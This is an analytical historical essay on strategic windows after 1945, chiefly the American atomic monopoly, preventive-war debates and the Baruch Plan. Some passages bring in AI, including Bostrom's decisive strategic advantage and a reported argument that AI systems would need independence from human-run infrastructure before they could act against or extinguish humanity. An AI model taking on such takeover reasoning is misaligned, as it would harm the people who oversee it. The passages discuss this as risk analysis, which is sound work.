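# Strategic Windows since 1945 and Whether They Were Used

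## What a strategic window is and how to judge its use

A strategic window is a limited period in which one side, usually a state, holds a large advantage that it expects, or ought to expect, to lose. The advantage may be a weapon, a technology, a secret, or more wealth and military strength than anyone else. The best-known window opened in 1945, when the United States became the only country with atomic bombs, and started to close in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Other cases are the Soviet lead in space after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, the British reading of German ciphers during the Second World War, and the years after the Cold War in which the United States had no military equal. Some holders used the period to secure treaties, build alliances or make stockpiles safer. Others let it run out, and a few governments planned around windows that did not exist.

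Political scientists mostly use the word "window" to explain wars. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera's lecture notes for a 2018 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ties windows to the hypothesis that war becomes more likely as the relative power of states fluctuates more. A state in decline may start a preventive war to avoid fighting a stronger opponent later. But a state can also use a temporary advantage without fighting. The study of institutions has a related idea, the critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, describes a model in which brief phases of flux, when more dramatic change is possible, interrupt long stretches of institutional stability. In 1945 the world had both a critical juncture, which depends on how open the rules are to change, and a window, which depends on how unequal the states are in power.

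### Lead time and decisive advantage

Lead time is how long the follower needs to match what the leader can do now. It can differ from the length of the window. The first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly, but the Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal, so the American advantage may have lasted longer. A window can also close early if the follower finds a cheap way to counter a weapon it cannot yet build.

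In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let the holder achieve "complete world domination". The holder could then form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton might be a tyranny, a democracy, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. Bostrom was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, but he used the American atomic monopoly as a rough historical parallel. He wrote only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

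Most windows fall well short of that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would negate rivals' nuclear deterrent and leave them at the holder's mercy. The distinction also helps in judging past windows, since a state can be far ahead and still be unable to dictate to an opponent that can destroy its cities.

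A writer for the Lowy Institute reports that learning Bostrom's phrase made Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand. But according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of an AI race typically avoid the phrase and use softer wording, such as "robust military superiority", which comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Superiority is a much weaker claim than domination, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

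### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technology races to get a sense of plausible gaps between first and second place.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
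| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Half of the lags lasted four months or less and the other half lasted three to five years, so an average would not represent any of them. Bostrom concedes that the figures also depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 involved fusion reactions, but only the bomb of 1955 drew most of its power from them. Counting the 1953 bomb shortens a three-year lead to a year or less.

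The length of a lead also depends on which follower the leader is worried about. The United States had a four-year lead in fission bombs over the Soviet Union and a nineteen-year lead over China. The two superpowers put people into space in 1961, and no third country did so until China in 2003. Bostrom's six races were all between two very large states that were both trying hard, and leads ought to be shortest in that situation.

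Spies and open publications gave followers information, the leader's success showed that the goal was achievable, and fear of falling behind made funding easier to get. Leads lasted far longer when knowledge spread slowly. China, for example, kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. Leads can also last when nobody outside knows that there is a race. British government cryptographers had the main ideas of modern public-key encryption some years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

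The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is moving. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition led by the United States destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours and lost 292 dead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the war to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The gaps in Bostrom's table are all much shorter. But Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years could be enough if AI made technology advance ten to a hundred times faster. Thirty years of progress at the old pace would then take between about four months and three years. The argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster.

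Bostrom makes a related point with an example of a possible future, using invented numbers. Each project needs nine months to bring its AI from human level to the point where the system mostly improves itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the point of self-improvement. The historical lags cannot confirm this model because they all come from races at an ordinary pace.

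### Four ways to use a window

Converting an advantage means turning a temporary lead into something that outlasts it, such as a treaty, an institution, a defence or the removal of a danger. Not every use of a window does this.

The holder can use force, or threaten it, while the other side cannot answer in kind. Bostrom sketches the extreme version for the American atomic monopoly, in which the United States builds bombs as fast as possible, threatens to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and carries out the threat if necessary. Force is attractive because it needs nobody's consent, but the harm in the atomic case would have been, in Bostrom's words, "almost unthinkably large". The result may not last, because the target can rebuild and the holder must then be willing to strike again, perhaps with a smaller lead.

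The holder can also bargain. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, treats victory in a major war as a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the others, go home and abandon them, or try to turn its position into an order that they will accept. Ikenberry calls the last course locking in a favourable order. In the strict sense, lock-in is an arrangement that continues to bind after the power that created it has declined. The leader gives up some freedom of action in return for the weaker states' agreement. That agreement can be hard to win because they fear both domination and abandonment, and if they expect the leader to decline anyway, they have a reason to refuse now and wait for better terms.

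A third use is to build defences or remove dangers while there is time. A state can lock up loose weapons material, replace a weak cipher, or make a new technology safer before rivals develop it. Much of this doesn't require an opponent's agreement, and the benefit can outlast the lead, but the work has to start early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument against leaving AI safety work until just before someone builds powerful AI. Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime American bomb project, and Ord expects ideas to leak from AI projects at a similar rate, which would keep rivals close behind and leave very little time for safety work.

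Finally, the holder can try to lengthen the window through secrecy. Chinese law punished the export of silkworms with death. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz also covers, judged that he had limited or ambiguous success. Secrecy alone does not turn the advantage into a lasting gain. It is useful when the advantage keeps producing benefits, as intelligence does in wartime, or when the holder does something else with the extra time. Secrecy can also interfere with other uses of the window. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at nuclear control, for the view that it can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs. Threats do similar harm, because a state that has just received an ultimatum will be suspicious of the next treaty draft.

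### Judging a case

Judging how a holder used its window requires asking whether the advantage was real, whether the holder knew about it and knew when it would end, whether it could achieve what the holder wanted, what the holder did, and which results lasted.

Claims that a strategic window exists deserve scepticism. Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality", and the lecture notes quote Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. Governments have reasons to exaggerate a lead, their own or an opponent's. Besides counting weapons, one therefore has to know whether they worked, whether they could reach their targets, and what the other side could have done in reply.

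Holders of a real advantage can also fail to recognise it. According to Bostrom, Roosevelt and Truman both remained sceptical that the atomic bomb project would work or matter, even after it had reached full scale. It is even harder to know when an advantage will end, because that depends on a rival's secret work. Holders will not hurry if they expect the advantage to last twenty years, and may not start slow projects if they expect it to last six months.

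Even a very large lead may not get its holder what it wants without sacrifices it is unwilling to make. Technology that can destroy an army in four days cannot make a government sign a treaty and intend to keep it. A lead in prestige may win admirers but no concessions. Bostrom points out that states do not usually gamble to maximise their expected gains. For example, a state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Leaders also have moral limits, and they doubt, often rightly, that a drastic and irreversible step will turn out as promised.

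The holder's actions are usually the easiest part to establish, though they can include doing nothing or doing several things that work against one another. Judging what lasted takes longer, because an institution's success while its founder is still the strongest state is not yet evidence of lock-in. Lock-in can be tested only once the founder is weaker and the members could leave or rewrite the rules.

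### Wasted windows and hindsight

Anyone who calls a window wasted is making a claim about events that did not happen. James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* gives the general form of such claims: if C had been the case, E would have been the case. Here C is some other use of the advantage and E is a better result. Anyone making the claim has to show that the leaders could have taken C with the forces, money, political backing and information they had, and that E would have followed after the opponent responded.

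What a country could gain from a strategic window depends heavily on how its opponent would respond. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by dropping its few early bombs on Soviet cities and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would probably have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second reader added that nobody can falsify alternate history. That is true of a whole alternate history, but evidence about the number of bombs, the range of the aircraft and the state of Soviet air defences can rule out some versions.

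An alternative isn't feasible just because important people discussed it, either. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme. Most such proposals still fail. To show that one would have succeeded, a critic has to say who would have agreed to it and why.

Hindsight distorts the verdict in both directions. Delay in 1946 looks careless now that we know the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, but nobody in 1946 had that date. Restraint looks safer than it may have been because no nuclear war followed. Historians also have evidence of the harm done by the policies leaders chose, but not of the harm the rejected ones would have done. They can study the damage from the nuclear arms race, but can only estimate how many people would have died in a war that an ultimatum might have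 started. It helps to judge the decision by what the government could have known at the time and the result by what happened. The two judgments may differ, because a government can act sensibly and still gain nothing that lasts.

People have begun to ask about strategic windows again because of AI. Systems that may one day act against people still need them to run the power plants, chip factories and data centres the systems depend on. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed watching for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow without any humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra explains that AI systems would seem to need this independence before they could drive humanity extinct. During this period of AI dependence, people hold a large advantage that they may lose,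 though Cotra and Lee put its likely end decades apart. AI is usually compared with nuclear weapons, but critics object that those are a narrow military technology, while AI is used across the whole economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for instance when it shows that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

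## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Anyone who thinks that governments waste strategic windows is likely to start with this example. The advantage was real, but for most of the period it was much smaller than the public thought, and President Truman did not learn how small until April 1947.

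### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

The official totals come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers for the same years.

| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
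| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The two series differ by a factor of more than two in some years, and the Department of Energy warns that it may still revise its own. The difference hardly matters for judging the monopoly. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), defeating the Soviet Union was estimated to require about four hundred bombs. In both series, the United States did not pass that number until 1951, two years after it lost the monopoly.

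The early bombs were not ready for use either. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bomb programme from the Army in January 1947. According to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), its chairman, David Lilienthal, handed Truman a short report on 3 April that left the number of bombs blank, and told him the number aloud. Truman then read that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. Truman later kept this information locked in a personal safe.

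Production was also in trouble. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made the plutonium, were in precarious condition, and the process for separating the plutonium was wasteful. The uranium enrichment plants were running well, but only the inefficient bomb design dropped on Hiroshima used their product. Important parts were scarce. The rapid growth of 1948 and 1949 came after the commission had begun to fix these problems and after tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 had proved designs that got more explosive power from the same material.

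Delivering the bombs was a further problem. The first plan for a war against the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946 under the name Pincher, relied on bomber bases in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). In 1947 a writer in an Air Force journal proposed sending bombers on one-way missions. As late as 1950, the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* referred to doubts about whether the B-36, the newest long-range bomber, could get an atomic bomb through to a Soviet target. By June of that year the Air Force had more than 260 aircraft able to carry out atomic attacks on the Soviet Union, but the monopoly had ended in 1949.

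### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the planned atomic offensive would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the Air Force, who reported in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) covers the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 target areas in Soviet cities over about 30 days.

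Their instructions favoured the bombers. They had to assume that every bomb would reach its target, because another study was examining the chances of delivery. They also assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The official stockpile for 1948 was 50 bombs, fewer than one for each target area.

On these assumptions the attack would kill up to 2.7 million of the roughly 28 million people in the 70 cities and injure another 4 million. Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, and the oil industry would suffer more than most. The Harmon Report predicted that none of this would make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control of the population. For most Soviet citizens, the bombing would confirm official propaganda and strengthen the will to fight. Above all, the Soviet army would still be able to advance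 quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, slowing only later as fuel and equipment ran short.

The committee still valued the bomb highly because no other weapon could do serious damage to Soviet war industry so quickly, and it recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report, but described its conclusions about morale as informed opinion on a controversial subject. That caution is fair, since nobody had seen how a dictatorship would behave after losing dozens of cities. The judgment about the Soviet army is more reliable, because it depends mainly on how much fuel and equipment the troops already had.

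American planners acted on that judgment. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. The planners expected to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent, as the Allies had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow imagined much the same war. Even with a monopoly, then, the United States could have done terrible harm to the Soviet Union but could not have protected its allies from invasion.

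### Guessing when the monopoly would end

How urgently the United States needed to act depended on how long its monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects forecasts by officials, scientists and journalists of when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
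| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least 4 years, and possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

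The CIA made its forecast eleven months before the Soviet test, and the date it considered most probable was almost four years too late. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come", but later called this a bad guess.

"Five years" was the most popular answer in 1945 and remained popular in 1948. Gordin attributes this to vagueness about what people were predicting. A country might "have the bomb" when its scientists understood the design, when it could make the nuclear material, when it tested a device, or when it had enough bombs and aircraft to attack American cities. Forecasters seldom said which they meant, so they could honestly repeat the same number while the starting point moved forward. The first of the CIA's two dates, 1950, was about five years after the American explosions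 of 1945, and the second, 1953, was about five years after the forecast. Agreement on the number also made people more confident, although they had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning.

Those with the most secret information tended to make the worst guesses about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew that the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and its partners bought uranium, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Few outsiders knew this, and a long delay must have looked almost certain to anyone who did. But uranium had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had prospected for it, and it later turned out to be fairly plentiful.

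Gordin does not conclude that the physicists understood the problem better. The shortage of uranium and the wrecked state of Soviet industry did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But the forecasters had left out Stalin's power to strip factories from occupied Europe and to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet espionage, though he knew more about it than any of the other forecasters. American intelligence could not correct such errors because it had no agents inside the Soviet Union. The armed services also made forecasts that suited their own interests. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later.

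According to Holloway, the first Soviet atomic test came twenty months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946. Had its scientists met that date, the American monopoly would have ended around the start of 1948, when the official American stockpile was about 13 bombs.

Buying up uranium probably did more than any other American measure to lengthen the window, since Gordin judges that the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. But the arrangement was fragile. In April 1947, Hewlett and Duncan report, Lilienthal told Truman that miners in the Congo would exhaust most of the ore down to 150 metres that year, and the mine might then have to close for a year while its owners sank a new shaft. The Belgian Communists had just gone into opposition and were free to attack the uranium sales. The United States also had to share the ore with Britain, which had insisted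 on half the deliveries for part of 1946 although it had no immediate use for them.

### Diplomacy and the Berlin bombers

Truman believed in 1945 that the bomb would help him deal with Stalin, although Holloway thinks this was a secondary reason for using it against Japan. The first test came in September, when Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet and other foreign ministers in London to discuss the peace settlement. The Americans hoped the Soviet delegation would be more accommodating, but it was stubborn. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, and said the right response was "tenacity and steadfastness".

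Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima also shortened the window. The Soviet bomb project was small before August 1945, but two weeks after the bombing he signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme. Any American attempt to profit from the bomb's prestige would have had to work before that programme succeeded.

It is hard to say how much Byrnes might have gained, because the United States wasn't demanding much. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that Byrnes had already made the main decisions at Potsdam in July 1945: the Soviet Union would dominate the countries its army occupied, and the Western powers would keep it out of the rest of Europe. The United States would have welcomed a free Eastern Europe but did not intend to risk a war for it. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control, but the negotiations failed.

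Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. He came closest during the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of the city, and the Western powers began to supply them by air. In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain and Germany. The deployment was meant to signal that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe if it had to. Holloway calls it the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy during the period. But these B-29s had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the United States sent no nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and April 1951.

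Stalin kept the blockade going for another ten months, so the bombers did not force a quick retreat. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft. The bombers may have contributed to that restraint, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war with the Western powers, and a single crisis does not show how much each mattered. Holloway finds that the bomb generally made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because they did not want to look easy to intimidate.

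The bomb made American leaders more confident about promising to defend other countries, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This was perhaps its most useful political effect, and it required no concession from Stalin.

### The case for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the advantage more directly. They believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only safe course was to destroy an enemy's bombers and bomb factories before it could use them. This would be easiest while the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, made the legal and moral argument. He had written in a report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy another country. By that reasoning, attacking the force would count as defence.

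Gentile shows that such ideas had support well beyond the Air Force. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a heavily nuclear preventive war in a secret memorandum to the Navy's General Board. He also sat on the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 1947 that board reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and asked for a new definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs did not argue against the change. They sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, so that Truman could consider them as a political decision.

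Civilians made similar arguments. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 paper, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell reasoned that Stalin's Soviet Union deserved a preventive war during the monopoly, just as Hitler's Germany had deserved one earlier.

These people did not all want the same thing. Preventive war differs from pre-emptive war, which answers an attack thought to be imminent, and some of the passages that Gentile quotes fit pre-emption at least as well. The Bikini board wanted to be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage, which might mean days or years before. Gentile thinks that officers were often deliberately cryptic because Americans strongly believed that their country should never attack first.

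The most public calls for preventive war came only after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and Air Force chief of staff General Hoyt Vandenberg removed him from the Air War College.

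The government had set out its reasons that spring in the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret policy review written after the Soviet test. *NSC-68* rejected a deliberate attack on the Soviet Union. It predicted that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin give in and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Harmon's committee had reached similar conclusions. *NSC-68* also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It did leave room for pre-emption, calling for American forces to strike before a Soviet blow landed, if possible.

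Truman dismissed preventive war in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking this as evidence of a settled doctrine of deterrence in the 1940s, because the military plans of the time were for winning a war. But Truman had received the Bikini report and did not adopt its proposal. There were both moral and military objections to preventive war, so it is impossible to tell whether the moral objection would have been enough if the Air Force had been able to promise a quick victory.

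### A wasting asset, 1949 to 1954

After its first test, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December, while the United States had well over a hundred bombs. In the title of an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, Trachtenberg called this remaining lead a "wasting asset", meaning one that loses value over time.

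The CIA estimated in early 1950 that the Soviet Union would have about 100 bombs during 1953, and 200 between the middle of 1954 and the end of 1955. Two hundred bombs delivered on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. The estimate was shaky, since nobody had worked out how many bombs Soviet aircraft could deliver, and the intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented for various reasons. NSC-68 nevertheless named 1954 as the year of danger. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, it proposed a military build-up so that the date would be "pushed into the future".

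Historians usually describe this as containment, a policy of stopping further Soviet expansion. Trachtenberg argues instead that the document's main author, Paul Nitze of the State Department, and Nitze's superior, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, wanted the United States to become so much stronger than the Soviet Union that it could push the Soviets back without fighting. They had rejected preventive war, but they accepted that this pressure would raise the risk of war. In effect, they hoped to reopen the window that had just started to close and use it for coercion.

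Supporters of a more aggressive policy ran out of time. The big decisions to rearm came in late 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, and took two years to transform the military balance. By then Truman's administration was about to leave office. President Eisenhower cut military spending, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy. Nitze complained in January 1953 that the United States was turning into a "hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone at a distance. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

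Judging by its stockpile, the United States was far better able to threaten the Soviet Union by 1954 than during the monopoly. It officially had 1,703 weapons that year, ten times as many as in 1949, with about eighty times the total explosive power. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could at least have struck America's European allies. The period in which the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic weapons was thus largely over before the United States had enough of them to expect a decisive result.

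Eisenhower did try to get some political use out of the larger arsenal. His administration hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, and he later credited the threat with producing the armistice of July 1953. Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, considers Stalin's death that March the key event. Trachtenberg doubts that many people now regret the failure to carry out NSC-68. He is judging with hindsight, but his view fits what Acheson and Nitze could have known about the risks they were proposing to run.

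### How much the monopoly could have bought

Critics who say the United States squandered its monopoly usually mean that it should have fought or threatened the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. Participants in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the historian Trachtenberg's work note his argument that the impulse towards preventive war in the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars believe. But in 1946 or 1947 the United States had only about a dozen unassembled bombs with which to threaten a country of continental size. By 1949 an American atomic attack could have killed millions of people, but the United States' own officers still expected Soviet troops to keep advancing.

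A more modest version of the charge is easier to defend. The government allowed the bomb programme to decay after the war, and the president did not know about it for more than a year. Better reactors, trained assembly teams and improved designs might all have come sooner. Hewlett and Duncan describe a commission that spent its first months in 1947 waiting for confirmation while senators argued over whether Lilienthal was too far to the left. Secrecy made matters worse, because the officers who estimated Soviet capabilities for the Harmon study's intelligence material had not been told the scale or timing of possible American atomic attacks and could not allow for them. A larger stockpile would have been a stronger deterrent if war had come. Stalin conceded nothing under pressure, however, so it is less clear that a larger stockpile would have obtained anything from him.

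That result agrees with later research on nuclear threats. In a passage quoted in *Rethinking the Bomb*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann conclude that atomic bombs "have bought precious little coercive leverage for states". Most explanations for this assume that both sides can retaliate. The American monopoly is therefore a hard test for the conclusion, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the United States still gained few visible concessions. One reason is that using the bomb would have been out of proportion to the matters in dispute in London or Berlin, and both Truman and Stalin could see that. The Soviet army could also threaten Western Europe in return.

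Others credit the monopoly with preventing a Soviet invasion there. Holloway agrees that it made Stalin cautious, and for the Americans it was a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. But it could have prevented an invasion only if Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and contemporary American studies predicted that it would avoid a major conflict for several years. In 1950 the CIA found no firm basis for thinking that the Soviet Union planned to expand by force if that meant fighting a stronger United States. But the same analysts thought that if American intervention were unlikely, the Soviet Union would probably use its army to help Communist parties take power in neighbouring countries. They were describing the effect of American strength as a whole, which included industry and the capacity to mobilise as well as the bomb.

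The end of the monopoly provides a partial test of whether it had been the main restraint on Stalin. If it had, Soviet policy should have become bolder afterwards. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Stalin agreed to help North Korea attack the South, which he had refused to do the previous September. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to this change of mind than the bomb, since Stalin had only a few bombs and knew that the nuclear balance had barely changed. The CIA saw no change in Soviet tactics in Europe.

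## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the world's uranium and the factories that turn it into explosives. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer at the United Nations, and it became known as the Baruch Plan. It was the US government's main attempt to gain something lasting from its atomic monopoly. The United States would give up a lead it was going to lose anyway, and in return no other country would build a bomb. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed.

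### From Bohr's appeals to a detailed plan

The idea of international control predates the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating, because he expected an arms race after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt. But the president came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk, and Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

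That September, two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, sent their own advice to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. They expected the lead to last at most three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They recommended sharing scientific information with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

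Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask for in return for atomic information. In December 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to make political reforms at home, and in July 1945 he still thought the United States should insist on them. By September he had concluded that Stalin would never agree and that the danger was too great to wait. In a memorandum dated 11 September, which he presented to the Cabinet just before he retired, he proposed a direct agreement among the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and the other two would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Stimson offered no way of checking that anyone kept the agreement. He also explained it so unclearly that some colleagues thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb.

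In November Bush worked out a plan that began with scientific exchange, moved to inspection, and ended with converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had by then found that the bomb did not make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, and in December he took a version of Bush's plan to Moscow. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

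The United States now needed a detailed proposal. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, who then ran a federal power agency, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the text. They finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report in less than eight weeks.

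### How international ownership would work

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and rely on inspectors to enforce it. They had started with this idea, which most people who had thought seriously about the problem favoured. Their main objection was that a peaceful atomic industry and a bomb programme share most of their steps. A reactor that supplies heat can also make plutonium. If countries own such reactors, only their intentions separate a power station from an arms factory, and inspectors have to work out what those intentions are.

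The consultants doubted that anyone could recruit enough inspectors. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. Each inspector would need to know as much as the engineers running the plant, but few good engineers would want to spend their careers looking for cheating. The host country would resent foreigners prying into its industrial secrets. A government that suspected its neighbour of evading the treaty would also have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

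The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. It defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and building the weapon. It therefore called for an international monopoly on mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Under some supervision, they could also generate power with "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb.

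This division was practical because a bomb programme needs uranium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has a good deal of uranium. An agency that controlled the uranium mines could therefore control the later stages too.

The agency, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, would own or lease the deposits and operate the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors. It would lease denatured fuel to countries and license their reactors. Its staff would design and run plants themselves, so they would know the technology well enough to recognise new ways of cheating. This work would also attract better people than inspection alone.

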